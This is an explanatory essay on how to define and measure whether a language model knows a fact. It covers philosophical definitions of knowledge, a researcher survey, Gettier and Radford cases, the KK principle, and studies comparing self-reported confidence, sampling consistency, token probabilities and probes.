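Each test so far assumes some idea of what knowledge is. For instance, *Inside-Out* treats it as ranking right answers above wrong ones, while WikiProfile requires a model to answer four questions correctly. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has more developed ideas, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five of them to language models in *Defining Knowledge*.

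### Five definitions

| Knowledge as | Philosopher | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | Be confident of a true proposition and everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | Be confident of a true proposition and have a rationale for it |
| A basic state | Timothy Williamson | Have the proposition in its "knowledge bank" |
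| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | Be confident of a true proposition because of a process aimed only at truth |
| Useful belief | J. L. Austin | Probably meet the true-belief conditions for the proposition and its relevant consequences |

Sartwell's definition is stricter than it sounds because he has a demanding idea of belief. A model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it is much more confident of Berlin than of other cities. Sartwell also holds that no belief exists in isolation from others, which is why the table mentions consequences and contradictions. Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so Fierro and colleagues concluded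 that the chatbot didn't know the fact.

That verdict may be too harsh. People say "mammals don't lay eggs" while allowing for exceptions, and the same chatbot described a group of egg-laying mammals when told to explain its answer step by step. More generally, although one contradiction is enough to fail a model, no test can show that it believes everything that follows from a proposition, and people don't meet that condition either.

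Fierro and colleagues also used the step-by-step explanation to test for justified true belief. They judged its reasoning correct and concluded that the chatbot did know that platypuses are mammals, so it met this definition of knowledge but failed another for the same fact. For a date or a name, there may be nothing to reason from, and a tester would have to trace the answer to a training document that states it. A model can also give a good rationale that played no part in producing its answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) therefore examines both whether a model's explanations are plausible and whether they match the structure of its behaviour.

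The "knowledge bank" is harder to test. If it contains whatever the model outputs, every confident error counts as knowledge. If it is a separate component, researchers have to find it, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. They recommend using other definitions. This one also matches Williamson's account poorly because it doesn't require truth. Williamson denies that philosophers can break knowledge down into belief plus other conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, he accepts that people can know only what is true.

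To test for intellectual virtue, the tester has to find out why the model gave its answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data, or whether its internal mechanisms show that it recalled the answer or guessed. They call the choice of test an open question. It is hard to say what would make a text predictor aim "only" at truth, but Ernest Sosa's version of the theory avoids this problem. He compares a knower to an archer whose arrow hits the target because of skill, and not because two gusts of wind cancelled out. A tester could look for that kind of skill without deciding what the model is aiming at.

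Austin's definition is the easiest to apply. If a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, it should usually also name the right league and country. Fierro and colleagues suggest 95 per cent as a possible threshold. The Llama chatbot meets the definition in the platypus example because its mistaken claim about mammals and eggs is true of nearly all mammals. The tester still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and a different choice could change the result.

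### What researchers think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, of whom 50.4 per cent called themselves philosophers and 36.2 per cent computer scientists. Respondents read an invented case in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then said how much they agreed with five statements about what it means to know this.

| Knowledge as | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
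|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The philosophers favoured intellectual virtue most, but it has no agreed test. Most of them rejected useful belief, which Fierro and colleagues consider close to how models are currently tested. The wording may have affected some results, because the statement about true belief left out the condition about consequences, and the word "useful" may have suggested that knowledge must serve a practical goal.

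Few respondents (22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists) ruled out knowledge in non-human entities generally, but respondents were more doubtful about language models.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

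With only about 38 computer scientists, the difference between 34 and 31 per cent is one person. "Now" also meant 2024.

### A correct guess

Suppose a model is asked when Queen Elizabeth I died, spreads its probability evenly over 20 years and happens to output the correct year, 1603. Aikin (2010) notes in *'Knowledge Is True Belief' Rebutted* that Sartwell doesn't count guesses as beliefs, so Sartwell would not call this knowledge. Neither would the adapted definition, because the model's confidence is low.

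A confident answer can still be a guess. Aikin imagines a gambler who bets his house on the number three because he loves that number, fully believes it will win, and turns out to be right. The fine-tuned chatbot that answered "Alençon" thousands of times was in a similar position whenever that answer happened to be correct. The true-belief definition would then count the question as known, as long as none of the chatbot's other beliefs contradicted the answer.

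Some philosophers accept a weak sense of "know" that allows this. A teacher can find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria by counting those who answer "Vienna". Most benchmarks count a model's correct answers in the same way. Aikin replies that people let the gambler say he "knew" because correcting him isn't worth the trouble, and that his wife would want better grounds. A developer who needs the model to be right next time is closer to the wife's position.

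Requiring a justification excludes the gambler, but a justified answer can still be right by luck. A model might reason that Elizabeth came to the throne in 1553 and reigned for 50 years, so she died in 1603. She came to the throne in 1558 and reigned for 44 years, and the two mistakes cancel out. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper made them famous. Fierro and colleagues would reject this answer because they check each step of the reasoning, but it might pass a test that required only a plausible rationale.

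### The unconfident examinee

The philosopher Colin Radford described the opposite case in 1966. Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* retells his example, in which a French Canadian named Jean insists he knows no English history when Tom quizzes him on it. Jean gives many correct answers, including 1603 for Elizabeth's death, although he feels he is guessing. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date without believing it.

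His evidence is Jean's other answers, which suggest that Jean once learned these facts and hasn't forgotten them. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting at least five out of ten right would be about one in 40 million. A record like that rules out the possibility that Jean guessed every answer, though any single right answer could still be lucky.

Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires belief. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) gave passers-by at an American university a version of a proposed counterexample that many philosophers had dismissed as unclear. Kate has studied a date for an exam, but she panics and writes the correct answer, "1603", as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 37 per cent of another 30 asked whether she believed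 it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that Kate does believe it, in the sense that the information is stored in her mind and panic is temporarily blocking it. When they reworded the questions to bring out this sense, people's answers again fitted the view that knowledge requires belief. Panic explains Kate's case better than that of Jean, who was certain that he knew no English history. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, suggest instead that belief requires mental assent and knowledge doesn't. On that view, both Kate and Jean could know the date without believing it.

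Jean's case is much like that of the chatbot that responds that it doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso but answers "Ouagadougou" every time it is told to guess. The table applies the five definitions to this chatbot and to the model that got 1603 by luck, using output probabilities to measure belief.

| Knowledge as | 1603 by luck | Ouagadougou every time |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Not known | Known, if its other beliefs are consistent with it |
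| Justified true belief | Not known | Known, if it has a rationale |
| A basic state | Known only if any output counts | Known |
| Intellectual virtue | Not known | Known, if the answer comes from recall |
| Useful belief | Not known | Known, if related answers are mostly right |

If the tester instead measures belief by asking the chatbot, its denial counts as a lack of belief. Ouagadougou then counts as not known under every definition except the basic state.

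### Knowing that one knows

Jean also seems to be a counterexample to the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something knows that they know it (Kp → KKp, where K means "one knows that"). If the principle were true, the grid's "unknown known" cell would be empty, because a model that knew an answer would also know that it knew it.

Cheng and colleagues did find trivia questions for that cell. A defender of the principle would have to say that the model didn't know the answers, even though it had always answered those questions correctly before, or that it knew that it knew them and refused to answer anyway. A weaker version of the principle requires only that the knower is in a position to know that they know. This version allows unknown knowns that the model could have recognised but didn't.

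Fierro and colleagues base their definitions on a logic that has the KK principle as an axiom, but they don't test for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that Jaakko Hintikka, who defended the principle in 1962, had in mind a very strong kind of knowledge. It requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give the knower a reason to stop believing. Such evidence has to rule out the possibility that one doesn't know, since discovering that would be a reason to stop. Few, if any, of a model's answers have such support, so Hintikka's standard would empty the unknown known cell mainly because almost nothing would count as known.

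Williamson argues against the principle by first considering a simpler state, feeling cold:

1. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up slowly and feels hot by noon. They pay close attention throughout but can't notice any change within a millisecond.
2. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise their belief could easily have been false, and a belief like that isn't knowledge.
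3. Suppose that anyone who feels cold, and is paying attention, knows it.
4. Then anyone who feels cold at one moment also feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this from dawn onwards leads to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon.

Williamson rejects the assumption in step 3. People also gain and lose knowledge gradually, so by the same reasoning they must sometimes know something without being in a position to know that they know it.

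Something similar could happen to a model. Suppose a fact counts as known if the model gets it right more than half the time, and the model can judge its own success rate only to within 5 percentage points. A fact that it gets right 52 per cent of the time is known, but the model can't rule out a rate of 49 per cent. Williamson's argument establishes unknown knowns only in borderline cases like this one. The chatbot that always names Ouagadougou is far from borderline, so the case for calling its answer an unknown known depends on examples like Radford's.

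Critics have attacked step 2. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water next to a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although this belief could easily have been false. Williamson's defenders can reply that step 2 is still plausible, because nobody could know that they feel cold if the feeling stopped a millisecond later without their noticing. *Anti-luminosity* rejects the argument about feeling cold but offers a separate counterexample to the KK principle.

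Philosophers now commonly reject principles of this kind, largely because of Williamson, according to *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows* (Tarnowski, 2026). But *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo, 2025) argues that one of Williamson's arguments can't simply be extended from knowledge to belief. A model might then always be able to tell what it believes without being able to tell whether that belief is knowledge.

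### Behaviour or belief

Some writers use "knows" only to describe what a model does. *The Polite Liar* (2025) evaluates a model's statements as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul propose the term "instrumental knowledge" for statistical connections that support useful predictions without human-like understanding. On this view, a question can count as known if the model answers it reliably under stated conditions.

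Others hold that knowledge requires belief and that models have none, so no question would count as known for any current model. According to the same overview, Mariel Goddu and colleagues deny that current models have genuine beliefs, and consider it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit them with even part of human knowledge, because this misleads people about the technology's limits.

Defenders of the behavioural view can object that this puts a question the model always answers correctly in the same category as one it never does. Opponents can reply that words such as "encodes" or "accessible" already mark that difference, without implying that the model would stand by its answer. If Murray and colleagues are right that knowledge doesn't require assent, a model that can't assent to anything might still know something.

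Those who think knowledge requires belief can also object that a lucky guess looks the same as a recalled answer. Further questions usually distinguish the two, as they did for Jean, but behaviour isn't always enough. *The Polite Liar* describes a chatbot that tells someone their package will arrive on Tuesday without any tracking data. Whether this is a guess depends on what information the chatbot had, which its reply doesn't show.

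A third position defines belief in terms of behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), describe the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough. The same paper finds that the probabilities models state in words measure belief fairly well, especially for highly capable models. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein require more than a single verbal report. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

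A tester could apply this to the chatbot that denies knowing the capital of Burkina Faso by asking it to plan a trip to that city. If it books flights to Ouagadougou and does equally well on similar tasks, its actions are evidence of belief despite its denial, and the question could count as known. If it asks the user which city is the capital, the tester has a reason to classify the question as unknown, even though the chatbot guesses correctly every time.

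## Why the definitions disagree about the same fact

The chatbot names Ouagadougou every time but denies knowing the answer, so it passes most tests of knowledge and fails self-report. In a self-report test, a tester asks the model whether it knows an answer, or how confident it is in an answer it has given. By this criterion, a question counts as known when the model claims to know the answer.

### Asking the model

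Self-report takes one extra question and needs neither a reference answer nor access to the weights. But the result depends heavily on how the tester asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used three formats with five small Qwen2.5 models:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
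- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a pass scores zero

If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.6 in advance, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the pass decision, and −0.07 between the number and the pass decision.

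Of the models' 15,000 confidence ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8 per cent of those questions. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a pass earns nothing, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that was really 90 per cent sure should therefore never pass.

Other small models also cluster near the top of the confidence scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, although probes on the same items separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) classes this as a failure of validity rather than calibration. Rescaling can correct confidence that is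 too high overall, but it can't separate answers that all received the same confidence score.

Larger models vary their ratings more, but the ratings may track something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for answer-token probabilities. The ratings predicted the later decision better than correctness, by a median of 0.13 for ratings given as labels and 0.20 for those given as numbers. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

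A model's stated confidence rating apparently predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This gap could arise simply because the model declines whenever its rating is low, so Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would decline, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. Four reasoning models also showed the gap.

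### The criteria side by side

The table compares self-report with the main definitions from earlier sections.

| Definition of "known" | What the tester observes | Reference answer needed? | Successes required | Threshold | Exposure to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: SliCK | 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers | Yes | One | Above zero | High |
| Behavioural: Idk labels | 10 sampled answers | Yes | All | 10 of 10 | Low |
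| Behavioural: some prompt | Probability of the correct answer in many wordings | Yes | One wording | Fixed in advance, such as 0.5 | Depends on hints in the prompt |
| Behavioural: every tested prompt | The same probabilities | Yes | All wordings | The same | Low |
| Behavioural: encoding | Eight answers to each of two tasks that include the source passage | Yes | One task | More than half of graded answers | Moderate, as the passage may help |
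| Behavioural: knowing, in WikiProfile | Eight answers to each of four questions | Yes | All four questions | More than half of graded answers | Low |
| Behavioural: multiple choice | Eight choices among four options | Yes | Most choices | More than half | High |
| Behavioural: consistency | Agreement among sampled answers | No | None | A chosen cut-off | A repeated wrong guess passes |
| Internal: probe ranking | Scores calculated from hidden states | Yes, also for training | All pairs, for a perfect score | None, as only order counts | The probe may favour plausible answers |
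| Self-reported | The model's statement about itself | No | Usually one reply | "Yes", or a chosen confidence | A model that always claims to know passes |

### One invented fact

Suppose an engineer called Ilse Varnholt designed the Skarnholm lighthouse, and a researcher tests one model on this fact. The fact, the model and all the results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
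| SliCK | 0 of 10 greedy and 4 of 160 sampled answers correct | WeaklyKnown |
| The same samples, if all must be correct | 4 of 160 correct | Unknown |
| Completing the source passage | 7 of 8 correct | Encoded |
| Direct question | 1 of 8 correct | Recall failure, if thinking doesn't help |
| Choosing from four names | 7 of 8 correct | Recognised |
| Probe | Ranks Varnholt above the other candidates | Known internally |
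| Self-report | "I don't know" | Unknown |

"WeaklyKnown" and "Unknown" describe the same 160 samples, so a better measurement could not reconcile them. The researcher has to decide whether four correct answers are enough to count the fact as known. Those answers may also be guesses if the model names Varnholt just as often for other lighthouses.

The direct question seems to give a higher success rate than SliCK, at 12.5 per cent compared with 2.5. With only eight answers to the direct question, this could be luck, since a model with a 2.5 per cent chance of success would get at least one of eight right about 18 per cent of the time. Temperature could also explain the difference, because SliCK samples at 0.5 and the direct question uses 1. If the model at a temperature of 1 gave one wrong name 70 per cent of the time, the correct name, Varnholt, 12.5 per cent and seven other names 2.5 per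 cent each, then at 0.5 Varnholt's share would fall to about 3 per cent, or about five correct answers in 160.

We can't in this way reconcile the model's failure on the direct question with its success when it is given the source passage or the four names. The passage and the names each give the model information that the direct question leaves out. Asking the direct question a thousand times would measure the failure more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

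As with the Volvo B58, a single correct ranking is weak evidence, because a probe that ranked four candidates at random would put the right one first a quarter of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding by Servedio and colleagues that a model's internal states only weakly distinguish the correct response among its own samples.

"I don't know" is a sensible reply to the direct question, since the model would otherwise give a wrong name about seven times in eight, but it poorly describes what the model has stored. In the four-way grid, the fact is a known unknown if having the answer requires being able to recall it, and an unknown known if being able to recognise it is enough.

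### How often the tests agree

Several recent studies have run more than one test on the same questions. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six tests on multiple-choice questions. They used the probability of the answer, the model's stated confidence, a classifier trained on hidden states, and a "none of the above" option. They also asked the model whether its answer was right and whether it needed more information. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) compared sampling consistency with token probability on the wrong answers that three models gave to four sets of questions.

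| Study | Tests compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Six tests, in pairs | Same verdict on 7 to 89 per cent of questions |
| Chauhan | Consistency and token probability | Same verdict on 58 to 79 per cent of wrong answers |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Three formats of self-report | Rank correlation of −0.07 to 0.25 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Self-report and a probe | Rank correlation of 0.09 |

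These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each test classes a question as known. If one test classes 96 per cent of questions as known and an unrelated one classes 4 per cent as known, they will agree on about 8 per cent. The 7 per cent agreement for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions, may therefore mostly reflect the choice of thresholds. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual procedure for choosing thresholds sometimes gave 0.98, which classed almost no questions as known, and sometimes 0.01, which classed nearly all of them as known.

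High agreement can be just as misleading. The "none of the above" option and the question about needing more information agreed most often of any pair, on 62 to 89 per cent of questions. For Mistral on MMLU, a set of academic questions, the published figures imply that these two tests accepted roughly 94 and 84 per cent. Two unrelated tests with those rates would agree about 80 per cent of the time.

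One test asked the Llama models whether their own answers were right, and its results agreed with those of the other tests about half the time. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it accepted about half the questions as known. A test that accepts half the questions will agree with any unrelated test about half the time, so its results had almost no connection with the others.

Chauhan's results show that two tests can also agree while both fail. On questions from SelfAware that nobody can answer, a consistency test and a second model acting as judge disagreed on fewer than 5 per cent of the wrong answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet both tests had AUROCs close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

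Chauhan mainly attributes the disagreement to consistency and token probability detecting different errors. A model may repeat the same wrong answer in many phrasings, each of them improbable. The answer then looks reliable by consistency but doubtful by token probability. Or a model may give a different wrong name each time, with nearly every token probable except the one that begins the name. The average token probability can then be high even though the samples disagree. If the model repeats one highly probable wrong answer, neither test will catch it.

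The low correlation between self-report and the probe in the study by Ghosh and colleagues needs a different caveat. Across all sets, it rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after they rescaled both signals separately for each model and set of questions. They attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. Two signals can both indicate that arithmetic is easier than obscure trivia and still differ on individual trivia questions.

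Sampling and the probe agreed moderately in most sets, but some of that agreement comes from the probe's training, because the researchers trained it to predict whether the samples would disagree. For most sets of factual questions, word statistics from the question alone predicted this disagreement about as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where it became informative.

### SliCK and P(True)

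Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK's Unknown label with P(True) as ways to classify a fact as unknown. They calculated P(True) for the reference answer to every test question and called a fact unknown if this value fell below a threshold.

They tried every possible threshold and recorded the share of questions each labelled unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on other questions and checked how many of the "unknown" ones it answered correctly, because a good label should select questions that the model then fails.

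SliCK labelled 33 per cent of the test questions Unknown, and the fine-tuned model answered very few of them correctly. When the researchers set the P(True) threshold to label a similar share Unknown, the model correctly answered many more of the questions with that label. They describe this comparison, which used a single model, as preliminary.

The outcome favours SliCK partly because SliCK and the later test both require the model to produce an answer, whereas P(True) only requires it to judge one. If the later test had required the model to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, P(True) might have predicted the results better.

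Some of the difference could also come from measurement error in P(True), which uses one judgement per question, while SliCK uses 170 answers. The published P(True) prompt also contains no solved examples, which tends to leave scores near 0.5. A fairer comparison would average P(True) over ten prompts with examples.

### Internal signals and expressed doubt

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese. They tested whether a model learns to express doubt from ordinary text, without the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

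The internal measure was perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Average perplexity was 31.3 on 92 descriptions of real historical events and 74.7, or 2.39 times as high, on 92 descriptions of invented events, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire.

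They also tested the model at seven points during training. The ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while expressions of uncertainty on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2 and 8 per cent with no upward trend. This result is the most direct evidence that an internal signal grew while expressed doubt did not, but it rests on only three prompts of each kind. In a separate comparison of the same size, the difference between real and invented events wasn't statistically significant, and for one dynasty the real event had the higher perplexity. The larger set confirms that the model ended up separating real from invented events, but not that the separation grew during training.

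Perplexity is also an indirect measure of historical knowledge. The researchers checked that each full description of a real event appeared at most once in the training text, and concluded that the model had combined what it had learned. But a phrase describing one real general's march appeared 40 times, while two phrases from the invented events never appeared. Familiar phrases could therefore explain some of the difference in perplexity between real and invented events. Because perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, *Inside-Out* would class it as an external signal.

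A count of phrases expressing doubt probably measures how well the model has learned a polite style, and is weak evidence of whether it can report what it knows. Officials in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model used such phrases more often for familiar questions (8.3 per cent) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5 per cent), though the researchers call this difference suggestive because all seven measurements came from one training run.

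The broader pattern appeared in other models without chatbot training. Of eight models in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese, six assigned significantly lower probabilities to invented events than to real ones, and none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The English and Japanese tests of expressed doubt used 5 to 20 questions of each kind, so they could have missed a small effect.

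### Measurement error and different abilities

One way to estimate measurement error is to repeat a test after a change that shouldn't matter. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the MMLU answer options given to Mistral, the six tests gave the same verdict on 63 to 93 per cent of questions. The least stable test, at 63 per cent, was asking the model whether its answer was right. A test whose verdict changes on more than a third of questions will often disagree with other tests because of measurement error.

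Part of the instability comes from the model changing its answers. Among the questions that a test accepted both before and after shuffling, the model gave the same answer only 53 to 73 per cent of the time, so the test was often judging a different answer. Overall scores can hide this instability. Small changes to the prompt left the least stable test's score for finding gaps in knowledge at about 0.5, even though the questions it rejected changed considerably.

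A standard formula in psychology shows how much such instability can weaken the link between two tests:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself, and the formula assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. The best match between formats of self-report in the study by Ghosh and colleagues was 0.25. If we assume that a probe would correlate at 0.8 with a repeat of itself, a self-report and a probe that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at no more than about 0.45. The observed 0.09 is well below that, so instability could explain a good part of the weak relation, but probably not all of it.

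Cut-offs create another kind of disagreement. Using 0.5 as the dividing line, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 questions with low stated confidence but high agreement among samples, and only nine with the reverse. In most sets, the rescaled stated confidence never reached 0.5, so almost no answer could count as confident, and this makes stated confidence look much too low. When the researchers subtracted one measure from the other instead, the average difference was almost zero.

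More prompts, better grading and sensible thresholds should reduce disagreements like these. Any that remain are more likely to come from differences in what the tests measure, and experiments on models' internal states give some direct evidence of such differences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used probes to predict two measures of confidence from the same hidden states. The probes explained 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities, and most of each share could not be predicted from the other measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that token probabilities don't explain stated confidence, which seems to draw on an assessment the model has already made by the time it finishes its answer.

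In *Causal Evidence*, hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probabilities. The hidden states evidently contained more information about the model's confidence than about whether it was right. Reading internal states instead of asking the model won't necessarily help a tester judge more accurately whether it is right.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

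Recall is the best guide to the answers users will get, provided the test uses the wordings and temperature they will encounter. By that standard, the model does not know who designed the Skarnholm lighthouse. Where one wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, it makes sense to require a correct answer for every wording and every draw.

To decide how to fix an error, developers can compare the model's results with and without the source passage, as Calderon and colleagues do. SliCK is better for choosing fine-tuning data because its labels predict which facts the model will fail to produce after training.

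A developer who has tried to remove a fact from a model, such as somebody's home address, should use the most lenient tests of whether the model knows it. If any wording of the question, passage, list of options or probe still brings out the address, the removal may have failed. To rule out guessing, the developer would need to compare the results with those for addresses the model has never seen. A reply of "I don't know" would be almost no evidence that the removal had worked.

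Developers of a deployed chatbot must rely on signals that don't require a reference answer for each new question. Ghosh and colleagues compared three such signals on the 842 questions for which all were available. By a standard measure, agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, and the probe fell in between. Stated confidence had the smallest calibration error, but only because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. The researchers advise against relying on stated confidence alone, although sampling takes about ten times as much computation.

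Probes take less compute to run but require access to the weights and a set of labelled answers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning. A check by a different model is still worth adding for errors that a model repeats with confidence.

Self-report is most useful for measuring awareness, but the tester also needs a separate measure of whether the model has the answer. When the aim is to teach a model when to decline, that measure should be recall. Someone who asks who designed the lighthouse is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong name, even if the model could have picked the right name, Varnholt, from a list.
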